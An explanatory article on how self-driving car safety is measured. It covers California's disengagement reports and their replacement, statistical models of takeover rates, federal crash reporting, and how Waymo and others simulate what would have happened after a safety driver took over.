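Zoox's cars went three times as far between disengagements as Waymo's, and chance alone is unlikely to explain this. If the events were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement for Zoox and 17,000 to 22,000 for Waymo. But this doesn't necessarily mean that Zoox's cars were safer.

The mix of roads can reverse a ranking of companies by miles per disengagement. Suppose company A has one disengagement per 50,000 miles on freeways and one per 5,000 in cities, while company B has one per 40,000 and one per 4,000. A is better on both types of road, but if A drives 90% of its miles in cities and B drives 90% on freeways, A averages about 5,500 miles per disengagement and B about 21,000. The old reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but only a monthly total for miles, so nobody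 could calculate a separate rate for each type of road from them.

Operators also differ in how readily they take over, and companies differ in which takeovers they report. In an early round of reports, The Robot Report noted one disengagement per 208 miles for Nissan, one per 160 miles for Zoox and almost one per mile for Mercedes. Mercedes may have had worse software, but it may also have counted more kinds of takeovers or told its drivers to be more careful.

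Publishing the figures also gave companies a reason to avoid takeovers. A company could improve its reported figure by testing on easier roads, narrowing its definition of a takeover or telling drivers to wait longer before stepping in. Waiting longer would make the car look safer even though it made the tests more dangerous. Readers can't tell from the annual counts whether any company did any of these things.

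The DMV said in its last release that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis" across companies. People still compared them. For example, Consumer Watchdog ranked Nuro against Waymo and Zoox in its release.

### Two statistical models of the same data

Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems, provided that its drivers, roads and definition stay the same. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles*. They analysed 479 disengagements that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox reported between December 2017 and November 2019. A car can go back to work after a disengagement and have another, so they used a model for recurrent events instead of one for the time to a first failure. For car i on day t, the expected number of disengagements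 is

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the company's rate per thousand miles. Companies reported miles by month, so the researchers assumed that each car drove the same distance every day of a given month.

One estimate of λ₀(t) used standard formulas from software engineering, which describe how the rate of faults falls as engineers fix them. The other used a flexible curve, built from smooth pieces called splines, that can follow almost any pattern. A formula that goes outside the confidence band around the flexible curve is too simple for the data.

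According to the best-fitting formulas, Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles, and Cruise's fell from 0.2 to 0.05. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, but this drop depends heavily on two cars that had all of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days while driving only about ten miles a day.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether some cars in a fleet disengaged more often than others, after adjusting for distance. They found no sign of this at any of the four companies.

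Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same data by company and month, using the model

expected disengagements = exp(α + βt) × miles

where β describes how fast the rate changes from month to month. The usual Poisson model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. Because disengagements varied more than this, Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error of β by the square root of the excess. For Waymo, β was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month, and its standard error grew from 0.011 to 0.016.

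With the larger error, Waymo's trend is no longer distinguishable from zero. The 95% range for the change over two years runs from a fall of about 72% to a rise of about 28%. Cruise's rate still fell clearly, by 7% a month, and so did Pony AI's, by 14%. Zoox's was flat. Pan and colleagues concluded that Waymo's figures justified more monitoring but not a claim of progress.

The two analyses also interpret disengagements differently. Hong and colleagues use the disengagement rate as a proxy for software reliability. Pan and colleagues call a disengagement a "human-gated surrogate" because a dangerous moment enters the data only if someone takes over. Both models still count each disengagement as a failure. In the formula C + qD, a disengagement is instead an event with an unknown outcome. Neither model estimates q, the share of takeovers that prevented a crash.

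Leaving aside the disengagements that the software starts, the reported rate is a product of three things:

reported rate = alarming moments per mile × share in which the driver takes over × share the company reports

Suppose the car and its drivers stay the same, but each month the company reports 5% fewer of its takeovers than the month before. The reported rate would then fall by 71% in two years. Both models would show a strong improvement, and adjusting for miles or extra variance would not reveal the cause.

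### The reports that replaced disengagements

Before California decided to drop disengagement reports, its draft regulations would have made them monthly, as Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load if New DMV Law Passes* describes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' association, had already questioned whether disengagements were a valid way to assess safety. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, objected that the definition was too broad, and Daimler Truck opposed monthly reports. In December 2025 the California DMV proposed a replacement, and its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the replacement's adoption the following April.

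The department's main reason was that many disengagements are routine or discretionary and have little to do with a failure of the automation. It accepted the companies' argument that, of the measures it was considering, disengagements had the least direct link to safety. Companies had an interest in reporting less, but independent researchers had also rejected the disengagement rate as an indicator of safety.

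The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists the reports each kind of permit requires. Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September.

| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures that led to a takeover | Monthly | | Quarterly, for Level 3 cars |
| Immobilised vehicles | | Monthly | Quarterly, for Levels 4 and 5 |
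| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | |
| Miles travelled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | Within five days or monthly | Within five days or monthly | Within five days or monthly |

A Level 3 car drives itself but needs a person ready to take over when prompted, while Level 4 and 5 cars can stop safely without one. Reports now include deployment miles, which closes the largest gap in the old data.

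The department defines a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies report a failure only if a person took over in response. They must state the cause and give the coordinates to four decimal places. That is accurate to about 11 metres, so anyone with access to the data could identify the road.

Only a driverless vehicle can have an immobilisation. In the December 2025 draft, this meant that a vehicle in an active travel lane could not continue driving. The report includes the speed limit, whether a person had to drive the vehicle away or a remote driver had to help, and whether the stopped vehicle was blocking an emergency vehicle.

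San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), objected that "active" was vague and that companies might not count a car waiting for remote help. Because the definition set no time limit, such a car could block a lane for 30 minutes without counting as immobilised. Two companies with identical cars could again report different numbers.

Braking counts as hard if the automated car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The report includes the distance to the object and how fast the gap was closing. If a car brakes for something 12 metres away and the gap is closing at 8 metres per second, it would hit the object in 1.5 seconds at that rate. These figures give analysts some information about how serious the danger was, even when there was no collision.

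The speed limit excludes most city driving. SFMTA pointed out that almost no San Francisco streets, apart from freeways, have limits of 35 mph or more, although slower cars can still kill pedestrians. It also noted that hard braking can indicate either good or careless driving. A car may brake hard because someone runs into the road, or because it failed to slow down earlier.

### Failures that the software never detects

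Excluding precautionary takeovers from disengagement counts assumes that someone can tell which takeovers were precautionary. This is easy when the software reports a fault, but much harder when the software makes a mistake without detecting it. Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian and does not slow down. The software reports no fault, and the driver brakes because of the pedestrian, not because of a known malfunction. The company may later find the mistake, or it may classify the takeover as precautionary.

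Templeton noted that a few disengagements in Waymo's 2018 data occurred because the perception system failed to detect something. In the earlier example with 400 events, a company that reported only the faults its software detected would report 15 and omit the five missed objects, which may include the most dangerous moments of the test.

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe is a harder case, because the software detected the woman but failed to predict her path. If an attentive operator had braked three seconds before impact, this would clearly have been a disengagement under the old rule, because safe operation required it. Under the new rule, Uber would have had to decide whether software running as designed had suffered a "malfunction or degradation".

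The new rule allows a broad reading. Its list of causes includes the actions of other road users, weather and construction, so it isn't limited to broken parts and software crashes. The department can ask a company for more information about a failure, but it can hardly ask about a takeover it doesn't know happened. SFMTA called the new term "entirely subjective" and possibly worse than "disengagement".

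Companies also have a reason to prefer a narrow reading. When they apply to expand a driverless testing permit, for example to new roads, they must submit the previous year's system failures. A company that investigates every takeover thoroughly may therefore have a worse record to submit than one that doesn't.

Hard-braking reports may not capture the events that disengagement reports omit, because they cover only braking in automated mode. If the safety driver takes control half a second before the car would have braked hard, there may be no braking event to report. If the company also finds no system failure, the public data include only the miles driven.

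A better rule would require companies to log every takeover automatically, with the vehicle's speed, the distance to the nearest object and how fast the gap was closing. Analysts, rather than companies, could then filter out the routine takeovers. This would produce a lot of data, but the department already expects companies to collect similar measurements for hard braking.

### The federal crash order

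The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counts crashes instead of takeovers. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, covers both automated cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. This rule prevents a last-moment takeover, like the one in Tempe, from removing a crash from the record.

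At 30 mph, a car travels about 400 metres in 30 seconds, so the 30-second window will include some crashes that the human driver caused well after taking over. For studying automation, including too many crashes is better than including too few, because analysts can exclude irrelevant crashes but can't add ones that nobody reported.

California's new crash reports follow the June 2025 version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order, and the DMV will keep using that version even if NHTSA withdraws it. This should make the state's records more complete. The Frisc found that several Waymo incidents in San Francisco, including one in which a car door struck a cyclist, were in the federal database but missing from California's.

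The table compares what each set of rules would capture:

| Event | Old California rule | New California rules | Federal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver takes over, but the car would have coped | Depends on the company's reading | No | No |
| Software detects a fault and the driver takes over | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software misses a pedestrian and the driver takes over | Yes | Depends on the company's review | No |
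| Car brakes hard by itself on a 40 mph road | No | Yes | No |
| Reportable crash ten seconds after a takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The federal order doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so calculating a crash rate from its data requires mileage from another source. California's mileage reports can provide this for crashes within the state. SFMTA also asked for mileage by county and large city, which would have made it easier to compare similar streets, but the department did not adopt this.

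Disengagement reports may return at the national level. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would create a national database of crashes and disengagements, according to the California Senate Transportation Committee. The bill would also override state rules, including California's new ones.

### Germany's approach

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving covers vehicles that can drive without a person on board in approved areas. A "technical supervisor" monitors them remotely and can switch the automation off. The vehicle's keeper must store data whenever the supervisor intervenes and after crashes, near-crashes, unplanned lane changes or swerves, and disruptions to operation. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can request the data.

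This avoids a weakness of both Californian systems, because a near-crash triggers storage even if nobody intervened and the software found no fault. It also keeps the data behind an intervention rather than only a count. But the law doesn't create an annual public table, so outsiders depend on the authority to examine or share the data.

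## Simulating what would have happened after a takeover

A disengagement report counts takeovers but doesn't show which ones prevented a crash. To estimate that, developers use counterfactual simulation, which computes how a recorded event would have continued without the intervention. Nobody can check the result directly because real driving data contains only one outcome per episode, as *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out.

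Determining whether a car would have crashed without the takeover requires a closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated car moves as the software commands. In an open-loop replay, the software processes the recorded sensor data, but the car follows the path the operator actually drove. Engineers can use this kind of replay to check whether the software detected a pedestrian. Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* notes that it can't show whether the car would have avoided a crash without the takeover. Applied Intuition has an interest in making this argument because it sells simulation tools, but the argument is correct.

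### Waymo's procedure

In their 2020 paper on Waymo's Phoenix data, Schwall and colleagues describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Take the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement, together with its sensor recordings. Run the same driving software onward from there for a few seconds to get the path the car would have followed.
2. Compare this path with the recorded paths of other road users. If the simulated car never overlaps with anyone, record no contact.
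3. If it does overlap with someone, replace that person's recorded path with one from a response model, which predicts how they would have reacted to the simulated car.
4. Check again for contact.
5. If there is still contact, estimate its severity.

Their example shows why the third step is necessary. A Waymo car detects a pedestrian near a crosswalk and starts to slow down. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind follows its recorded path and hits it. A real driver would probably have noticed the car slowing and braked.

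Suppose a Waymo car and the vehicle behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the software slows the Waymo car at 2 m/s² until it reaches 5 m/s. If the vehicle behind follows its recorded path, it hits the Waymo car after about 4.5 seconds. If the response model instead has the driver behind start braking at 7 m/s² after 1.5 seconds, the gap never falls below about 17 metres.

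Recorded paths can also hide a collision. If another driver swerved because the operator did, the second step would include that swerve, even though nothing in the simulation would have prompted it. The response model can't correct this because Waymo applied it only when the paths overlapped.

### How severe a simulated crash would be

To estimate severity, Waymo considers what the car hit, how fast and at what angle. It uses these to estimate how abruptly each vehicle's speed changed and the main direction of the force, and then estimates the probability of injury, using methods based on national crash databases.

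The result is one of the four ISO 26262 classes. S1 starts at a 10% chance of at least a minor injury, so a contact can be rated S1 even if it would most likely hurt nobody. S2 and S3 apply the same threshold to serious and critical injuries. Waymo split S1 by whether an airbag went off, or would be expected to, in any vehicle involved. It expected a front airbag to go off if the vehicle's speed changed by at least 10 mph.

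The estimate covers only the first impact, although a car might then be pushed into another lane and hit again. Schwall and colleagues consider this a small omission. In 99% of police-reported collisions between vehicles in comparable conditions, no later impact was worse than the first. The figure for fatal collisions was 95%.

### Why Waymo used the old software

To find out whether a car would have crashed if its operator had done nothing, Waymo ran each simulation from the moment of takeover with the software version that was driving in 2019. Using its newest software would have shown instead whether an improved car could cope with a situation that an older one got into.

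The *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) from the robotaxi company Motional describes what it calls resimulation, which replays an event from the road with a new software configuration and checks the response against pass/fail criteria. This works well for testing a software change, but poorly for correcting the crash rate over miles that the old software drove.

Schwall and colleagues add that results from the newest software could be misleading, because Waymo had already used the 2019 disengagements to improve it. Suppose an old version has 30 simulated collisions in a million miles, and engineers fix the causes of 25. Replaying the same takeovers with the new version gives 5 collisions. But in another million miles, the new version would meet situations the engineers hadn't studied, and it might have 15. The new version might also have approached some of the original 30 situations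 more slowly or in a different lane, making a takeover unnecessary.

Waymo also simulates whole drives with other software versions. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, explain that this is much easier to do at large scale. Simulating only the moments after takeovers is more credible, because the software under test controlled a real car nearly all the time. They argue that neither simulation nor real driving is enough on its own to decide whether a car is ready.

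### What the 2020 data showed

Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts in 6.1 million miles. The simulations predicted another 27, in fewer than 0.1% of disengagements. These 27 are Waymo's estimate of the hidden crashes, qD in the formula C + qD, although many would have been very minor.

Waymo classified the two actual contacts that a takeover had softened by their worse simulated outcomes, so its results list 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts:

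| Type of contact | Actual | Of which S1 | Simulated | Of which S1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Angled, such as at a junction | 1 | 1 | 14 | 10 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit the car | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 4 | 29 | 13 |

Only 4 of the 18 actual contacts (22%) reached S1, compared with 13 of the 29 simulated ones (45%). The contacts that operators prevented were therefore more severe on average than the ones that happened. The most severe contact was a simulated collision with a car that turned left across the Waymo car's path. It came close to S2, even though the simulated Waymo car braked and slowed by 12 mph before the impact.

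The counts are small enough that a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time even if simulated and actual contacts were equally likely to reach S1. Moving the two reclassified contacts back to the actual column would make the S1 share 20% to 30% for actual contacts and 41% to 48% for simulated ones, depending on how severe those two were. The simulated share would be higher in every case, but the gap could be as small as 11 percentage points.

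The types of contact are better evidence that the difference is real. An operator can brake when another car pulls out ahead, but can do little when one runs into the back of their stationary car. Most of Waymo's actual contacts were therefore rear-end collisions, many of them at very low speed, while about half of the simulated ones were angled collisions, which tend to be more severe. The actual contacts alone would leave out nearly all the collisions at junctions.

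Adding the simulated contacts raises the overall rate from about 3 contacts per million miles to about 8. The number of S1 contacts rises more steeply, from 4–6 to 17. A company that corrected only its overall contact rate for takeovers would therefore still underestimate how much harm the operators had prevented.

None of the 47 contacts reached S2 or S3. By the rule of three, the true rate of such contacts could still have been as high as one per two million miles, even if the simulations missed none. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that 6.1 million miles is too few to draw meaningful conclusions about collisions this severe.

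### One predicted response or many

In Waymo's response models, a person starts to react when events differ from what they expected, for example when the car in front brakes for no obvious reason. Their reaction takes time, and physical limits on braking and steering constrain it. Waymo calibrated the models on real collisions and near-collisions. It uses separate models for truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and for different situations, such as a car braking ahead or someone emerging from behind an obstacle.

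For the 2020 results, Schwall and colleagues used deterministic models, which produced a single response to each situation, for transparency and simplicity. In one case, a driver was travelling the wrong way late at night, and Waymo assumed from the driver's behaviour that they were significantly impaired or tired and would not respond at all. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph. An alert driver might have swerved or braked, so this S1 collision depends on Waymo's judgement of the driver's state.

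A probabilistic model instead gives a range of responses and a probability for each. In the example with the pedestrian, the driver behind can avoid the Waymo car by braking at 7 m/s² if they react within about 3.8 seconds. Nearly everyone would. But if 2% of drivers are distracted for longer than that, the chance of contact is 2%. The expected number of hidden contacts is the sum of these chances over all the takeovers:

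expected hidden contacts = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_D

where D is the number of takeovers and pᵢ is the chance that takeover i prevented a contact. Dividing the sum by D gives q.

Suppose 1,000 takeovers each have a 2% chance of contact and another 10 each have a 60% chance. A probabilistic model predicts 20 + 6 = 26 contacts. A deterministic model that always outputs the most likely outcome predicts none in the first group and 10 in the second. It misses all the contacts that happen only when someone reacts unusually slowly, and overcounts contacts in situations where most people, but not all, would crash.

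Rear-end crashes are a realistic test of these assumptions, because the person behind doesn't always respond in time. According to an NHTSA chronology, a Zoox test car with a safety driver braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it in Las Vegas in April 2024. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the car from behind. If the safety driver had taken over just before the braking, a simulation that assumed a typical attentive rider might have predicted no contact.

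A probabilistic model has the disadvantage of needing good data on rare behaviour. If only 1% of drivers were that distracted, the 1,000 takeovers in the first group would contribute 10 contacts instead of 20. Webb and colleagues report that Waymo uses both kinds of model and acknowledge considerable uncertainty about how people, particularly pedestrians and cyclists, would react.

Engineers can also vary the behaviour of other road users. *MixSim* (Suo, 2023) describes a system that recreates a real traffic scene with controllable simulated road users that react to the automated car. Engineers can then test what would have happened if, for example, an erratic driver had been slightly more aggressive. The results show how close an event was to a collision, but engineers also need to know how common such drivers are to calculate a crash rate.

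### Regression tests

A simulated takeover is useful to engineers even if it ends without contact. If the simulation reveals a way to improve the driving, Waymo uses it to develop and test the change. It also adds the event to a library of scenarios for regression tests, which check that new software hasn't lost an ability that an older version had.

Aurora's *Online to Offline* (2020) describes a similar process for one takeover. Another vehicle suddenly pulled off the road into a parking space, and Aurora's vehicle hesitated to go around it. The operators took over to avoid holding up traffic. A review team watched the recording and confirmed the problem, and engineers based 50 simulated tests on the event. One reproduced the scene exactly, and others changed details such as the speed of the parking vehicle. The takeover probably prevented no crash, so it would add nothing to a corrected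 crash rate.

A new version's pass rate on these tests doesn't show how often it will fail on the road, because the library contains mostly difficult or unusual moments and engineers have adjusted the software to handle them. If one version fails 20 of 1,000 tests and the next fails 10, the newer one is better at those tests, but it won't necessarily have half as many crashes.

Companies also test their software in situations that their cars have never met. Waymo (2022) describes a programme of simulated emergencies that compares its software with earlier versions and with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the road. Unlike a response model, which takes the place of another road user, this model takes the place of the Waymo car. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* put the software in the place of people who had been in real crashes. In every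 collision whose outcome the software didn't change, another vehicle hit the car from behind, which was also the most common type of actual contact in Phoenix.

### From predicted collisions to a release decision

The combined count of actual and simulated collisions also helps a company decide whether to release new software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo uses for this decision, including the predicted number of collisions per million miles at each level of severity. The prediction combines observed and simulated collisions, and also draws on near-collisions, from both testing and earlier operation.

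Waymo compares the predicted rates with those of human drivers and with its own earlier releases. It also examines particular kinds of interaction, since a lower overall rate could hide a new problem. The other criteria include cybersecurity, obeying traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often a car gets stuck.

The people responsible for each method write a report on the new release. A committee of senior leaders then drafts a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board makes the decision. The board can also limit how many miles the fleet drives, where it drives and how quickly the new software reaches all the cars. An error in the simulated collision rate would therefore not necessarily lead to an unsafe release. Other evidence could reveal the problem, and a gradual rollout would limit the harm.

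No single criterion has priority over the others, although Favarò and colleagues note that a single event has blocked a deployment. They don't publish the targets for any criterion, so outsiders know that simulated collisions affect the decision but not how many would be too many.

### What other developers have published

Aurora, which now develops self-driving trucks, uses simulation to help decide which interventions to disregard. Its *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) defines an indicator for the share of driving that needed no support from an operator on board or other staff on site. If a truck received support but Aurora's analysis, including simulation, finds that it didn't need it, the indicator counts those miles as driven without support.

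In the fourth quarter of 2024, 79% of loads needed no support by this definition. Excluding the first two weeks, when there was a software problem, the figure was 88%. Aurora's *1Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports 95% for the following quarter. These percentages include loads that had support the analysis found unnecessary, but they don't show how many. Suppose 70 of 100 loads have no support, 20 have support that the analysis finds unnecessary, and 10 have support they needed. The company would report 90%, but counting all support as needed would give 70%.

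Aurora's indicator measures commercial readiness rather than crashes, so it isn't comparable with Waymo's figures. But an overly optimistic simulation makes both look better, because it removes predicted collisions from Waymo's total and necessary interventions from Aurora's.

According to The Next Web (2026), Zoox's simulations deliberately search for the conditions in which a collision is most likely, and Zoox then weights the results by how often its fleet meets those conditions. If the simulated car crashes in one run out of ten at a certain kind of junction, and the fleet meets such junctions once in a million miles, they add 0.1 crashes per million miles to the predicted rate. The search can reveal dangers that no operator has yet had to handle, but predicting the crash rate requires knowing how common each danger is. Zoox hasn't published its fleet's current predicted rate, so outsiders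 can't compare it with the company's actual crashes.

After a takeover, the cameras record the street from the path the operator drove. If the software would have taken a different path, simulating it requires images from places where the car never was. Waymo (2026) explains that methods which reconstruct a scene from recordings break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the real one. Its new simulator, the Waymo World Model, instead generates the missing camera images and lidar data (laser distance measurements).

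Waymo suggests using the simulator to examine, for example, whether a car that yielded could safely have driven on. It can also run for longer than earlier simulators, which could help with takeovers whose consequences would have taken more than a few seconds to develop. But the images it generates show only what could plausibly have been behind a parked van, which may differ from what was there.

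### When driverless data replace simulation

When a car drives without an operator, nobody can take over from the driver's seat, so the outcome of any mistake is recorded rather than simulated. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the 2020 data with Waymo's first million miles without anyone behind the wheel. The later data also contain 20 contacts, all of which actually happened, so the total doesn't depend on a response model.

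They describe how a company has to rely on supervised driving and simulation before driverless operation begins, but can rely increasingly on what its driverless cars have done as it expands. Their chart of this change is illustrative, so it doesn't show how much weight Waymo gave to each source. The growth in mileage suggests the change was large. Only about 1% of the miles in the 2020 data were driverless, whereas by February 2026 Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver.

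Simulation is still necessary for new software, because an unreleased version has no driverless record. Favaro and colleagues explain that Waymo's predictions for a new release combine driverless results from earlier versions, supervised tests and simulations. The earlier driverless results are probably a good guide if the new version differs only slightly from the last, but they are less informative after a major change, such as a new set of sensors.

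Severe collisions are another reason to keep simulating, because they are so rare that even millions of miles of driving may include very few. Minor contacts are common enough that a company can quickly estimate how often they happen. Data on human drivers have the opposite problem, because the authorities usually record serious crashes accurately but never hear about many minor ones. Favaro and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of US collisions that damage only property go unreported to the police. They recommend studying minor contacts that could easily have been worse, and testing emergencies in simulation.

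A company may also need to return to supervised driving when it expands. Webb and colleagues describe how Waymo enters a new place or new conditions first with human driving, then with automation and an operator, and only later without anyone behind the wheel. If a company with millions of driverless miles in dry weather wants to operate in snow, its best evidence about snow will again come from supervised tests. It will have to simulate what would have happened after each takeover in the snow, even if it no longer needs to do this for dry weather.

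## How accurate simulated outcomes are

Once an operator takes over, nobody can observe what the software would have done next, so even perfect sensors couldn't show whether a simulation predicted it correctly. Developers can still test their simulations on events with known outcomes. These tests matter because contacts are so rare that even a simulator with very few errors can badly miscount them.

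### Three steps of a counterfactual

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* sets out a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl for working out what would have happened in a particular episode:

1. Infer the state of the world in that episode from everything recorded, including what happened after the takeover. This step is called abduction.
2. Replace the operator's action with the software's.
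3. Predict what would have followed.

Suppose an operator brakes near a side street, and a van pulls out two seconds later. The van was hidden from the car's cameras when the operator took over, but the later footage shows where it was and how fast it moved, so the simulation should include it.

A forecast uses only the recording from before the takeover. If H is that recording, F is the recording from afterwards and a is the software's action, the two calculations are

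forecast: P(outcome, given H and a)

counterfactual: P(outcome under a, given H and F)

A forecast may show a realistic street with no van. Forecasts could still give the right crash rate on average if the recording H contained everything the operator reacted to, but operators often react to things that are missing from it. Suppose operators take over 1,000 times after glimpsing a van at a junction, and the van pulls out 300 times. If the cameras missed the vans, and a van pulls out on 1% of ordinary passes, the forecasts will show a van pulling out in only about ten of the 1,000 cases.

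Waymo's procedure uses some of the later evidence, because it keeps other road users' recorded paths unless they overlap with the simulated car's. When it replaces someone's recorded path with a response model, it can lose evidence about how alert that person was.

### World models that lose real events

A driving world model is a neural network that generates the video a car's camera would record along a chosen path. Developers often present these videos as counterfactuals. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* tested this claim on two public models, Vista and DrivingWorld, using the CARLA driving simulator, which can rerun the same scene.

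The researchers created 186 cases in which another vehicle pulled out of a side street, cut in or braked ahead. They recorded each case with the car's original motion, and again with the car accelerating, braking or stopping instead. The second recording provided the true counterfactual outcome. They also recorded the changed motion without the other vehicle's manoeuvre, to show what a video would look like if it left out that manoeuvre.

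Each model received 1.5 seconds of history and the car's new path, and generated the next second. The researchers used an image-recognition network to compare the generated video with the true outcome and the no-event version. If Δ is a video's similarity to the true outcome minus its similarity to the no-event version, the score is

recovered fraction = (Δ(generated) − Δ(no event)) / (Δ(true) − Δ(no event))

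A score of 0 matches the no-event version and 1 matches the true outcome. At 0.5, the generated video is equally similar to both.

| Event | Vista | Vista with repair | DrivingWorld | DrivingWorld with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle leaves side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Vehicle cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

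Without the repair, both models' videos were closer overall to the version in which the event never happened. In one example, a vehicle cut in ahead of the car. Vista removed that vehicle, while DrivingWorld left it in its original lane. An analyst judging a takeover from either video could easily have concluded that the operator took over for no reason.

The repair gives the world models the later footage they lacked. Software estimates the distance to each point in that footage, then redraws the points as the camera would have seen them from the new path. The world model fills in the areas the original camera never saw. The repair needs no retraining, but with it Vista takes about 90 seconds per case instead of 47.

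Redrawing the recorded points raised the scores to 0.68 and 0.67 before the world model filled in the rest, so nearly all of the gain came from using the later recording.

A high score doesn't show that a vehicle is in exactly the right place. When the researchers supplied footage of a similar event from another case, the score was still 0.62 for Vista and 0.64 for DrivingWorld, although a separate measure of visual error more than doubled. Whether two cars touch can depend on a few centimetres, and the study didn't measure contacts. The models were also given simulated images unlike their training footage, so they might do better on real video.

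The benchmark covers only one second, during which the other vehicles follow a script and don't react to the car. This is reasonable because people take about a second to respond. Over a longer period, the repair could preserve behaviour that the software's action would have changed. For example, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed would keep walking.

### How a small error can double the count

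Waymo's simulations found 27 contacts in more than 27,000 disengagements. If the simulator missed one contact per thousand disengagements and made no other errors, it would be right 99.9% of the time but miss about 27 contacts. Operators would then have prevented about 54 contacts instead of 27. Adding the 20 actual contacts gives a total of about 74 instead of 47, or about 12 per million miles instead of 8.

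Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the error could go either way. Some simulated contacts might not have happened, and some takeovers that looked harmless might have prevented one. If K is the true number of prevented contacts, D is the number of disengagements, s is the share of true contacts that the simulator finds and f is the share of harmless disengagements in which it wrongly predicts contact, then

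predicted contacts = sK + f(D − K)

With D at 27,000 and 27 predicted contacts, the true number could be very different:

| True contacts found (s) | False contacts (f) | True number (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 27 |
| 50% | None | 54 |
| 100% | 1 in 2,000 | About 14 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 27 |

In the last row, the total is right only because the false and missed contacts cancel out. About half of the predicted contacts are false, and the simulator misses half of the true ones. Engineers relying on these predictions would try to fix problems that don't exist and overlook real ones.

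Simulations probably miss some contacts because their models of other drivers are unrealistic. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to model how far drivers depart from their expected acceleration. A bell curve fitted ordinary driving well, but departures of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common in the recorded driving as it predicted. A curve that allowed more extreme behaviour predicted their frequency almost correctly, and simulations that used it produced crash rates consistent with real-world statistics.

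*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a similar problem. The researchers copied a simulated scene at one instant and made the leading car brake in the copy. With the default settings, the simulated driver behind always kept such a large gap that there were no contacts. The researchers then varied the drivers from timid to aggressive and reported the smallest gap as well as any contact. The smallest gap is useful for takeovers too, because a simulated miss by 10 cm deserves much less confidence than a miss by 10 metres.

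### Checking against known outcomes

The most direct test of s is to simulate crashes that actually happened, such as those where the operator took over too late. Analysts can start the simulation just before the takeover, feed in the operator's recorded braking and steering, and check whether it produces the same contact at the same speed. They can then remove the operator's actions to estimate what the software would have done, although there is no recording to check that estimate against.

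Waymo had only two contacts after a disengagement. A simulator could reproduce both and still miss most contacts of that kind. If it reproduced 20 out of 20, then s, the share of true contacts it reproduces, would be at least 86% with 95% confidence. In that case, 27 predicted contacts would mean no more than about 31 true ones, assuming none of the predicted contacts were false.

The known crashes would also have to resemble the prevented ones, which is doubtful. Waymo's actual contacts were mostly rear-end collisions, while most of its simulated ones were not. A simulator could reproduce every rear-end collision and still predict poorly how drivers behave at junctions.

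Checking the simulator against ordinary driving is easier but much less informative. A team can pick moments when nobody took over, simulate the next few seconds and compare the result with the recording. But to show that the simulator misses fewer than one contact per thousand takeovers, the team would need about 3,000 representative cases with known outcomes and no missed contacts, by the rule of three. Ordinary moments aren't representative of takeovers, because almost none of them are dangerous.

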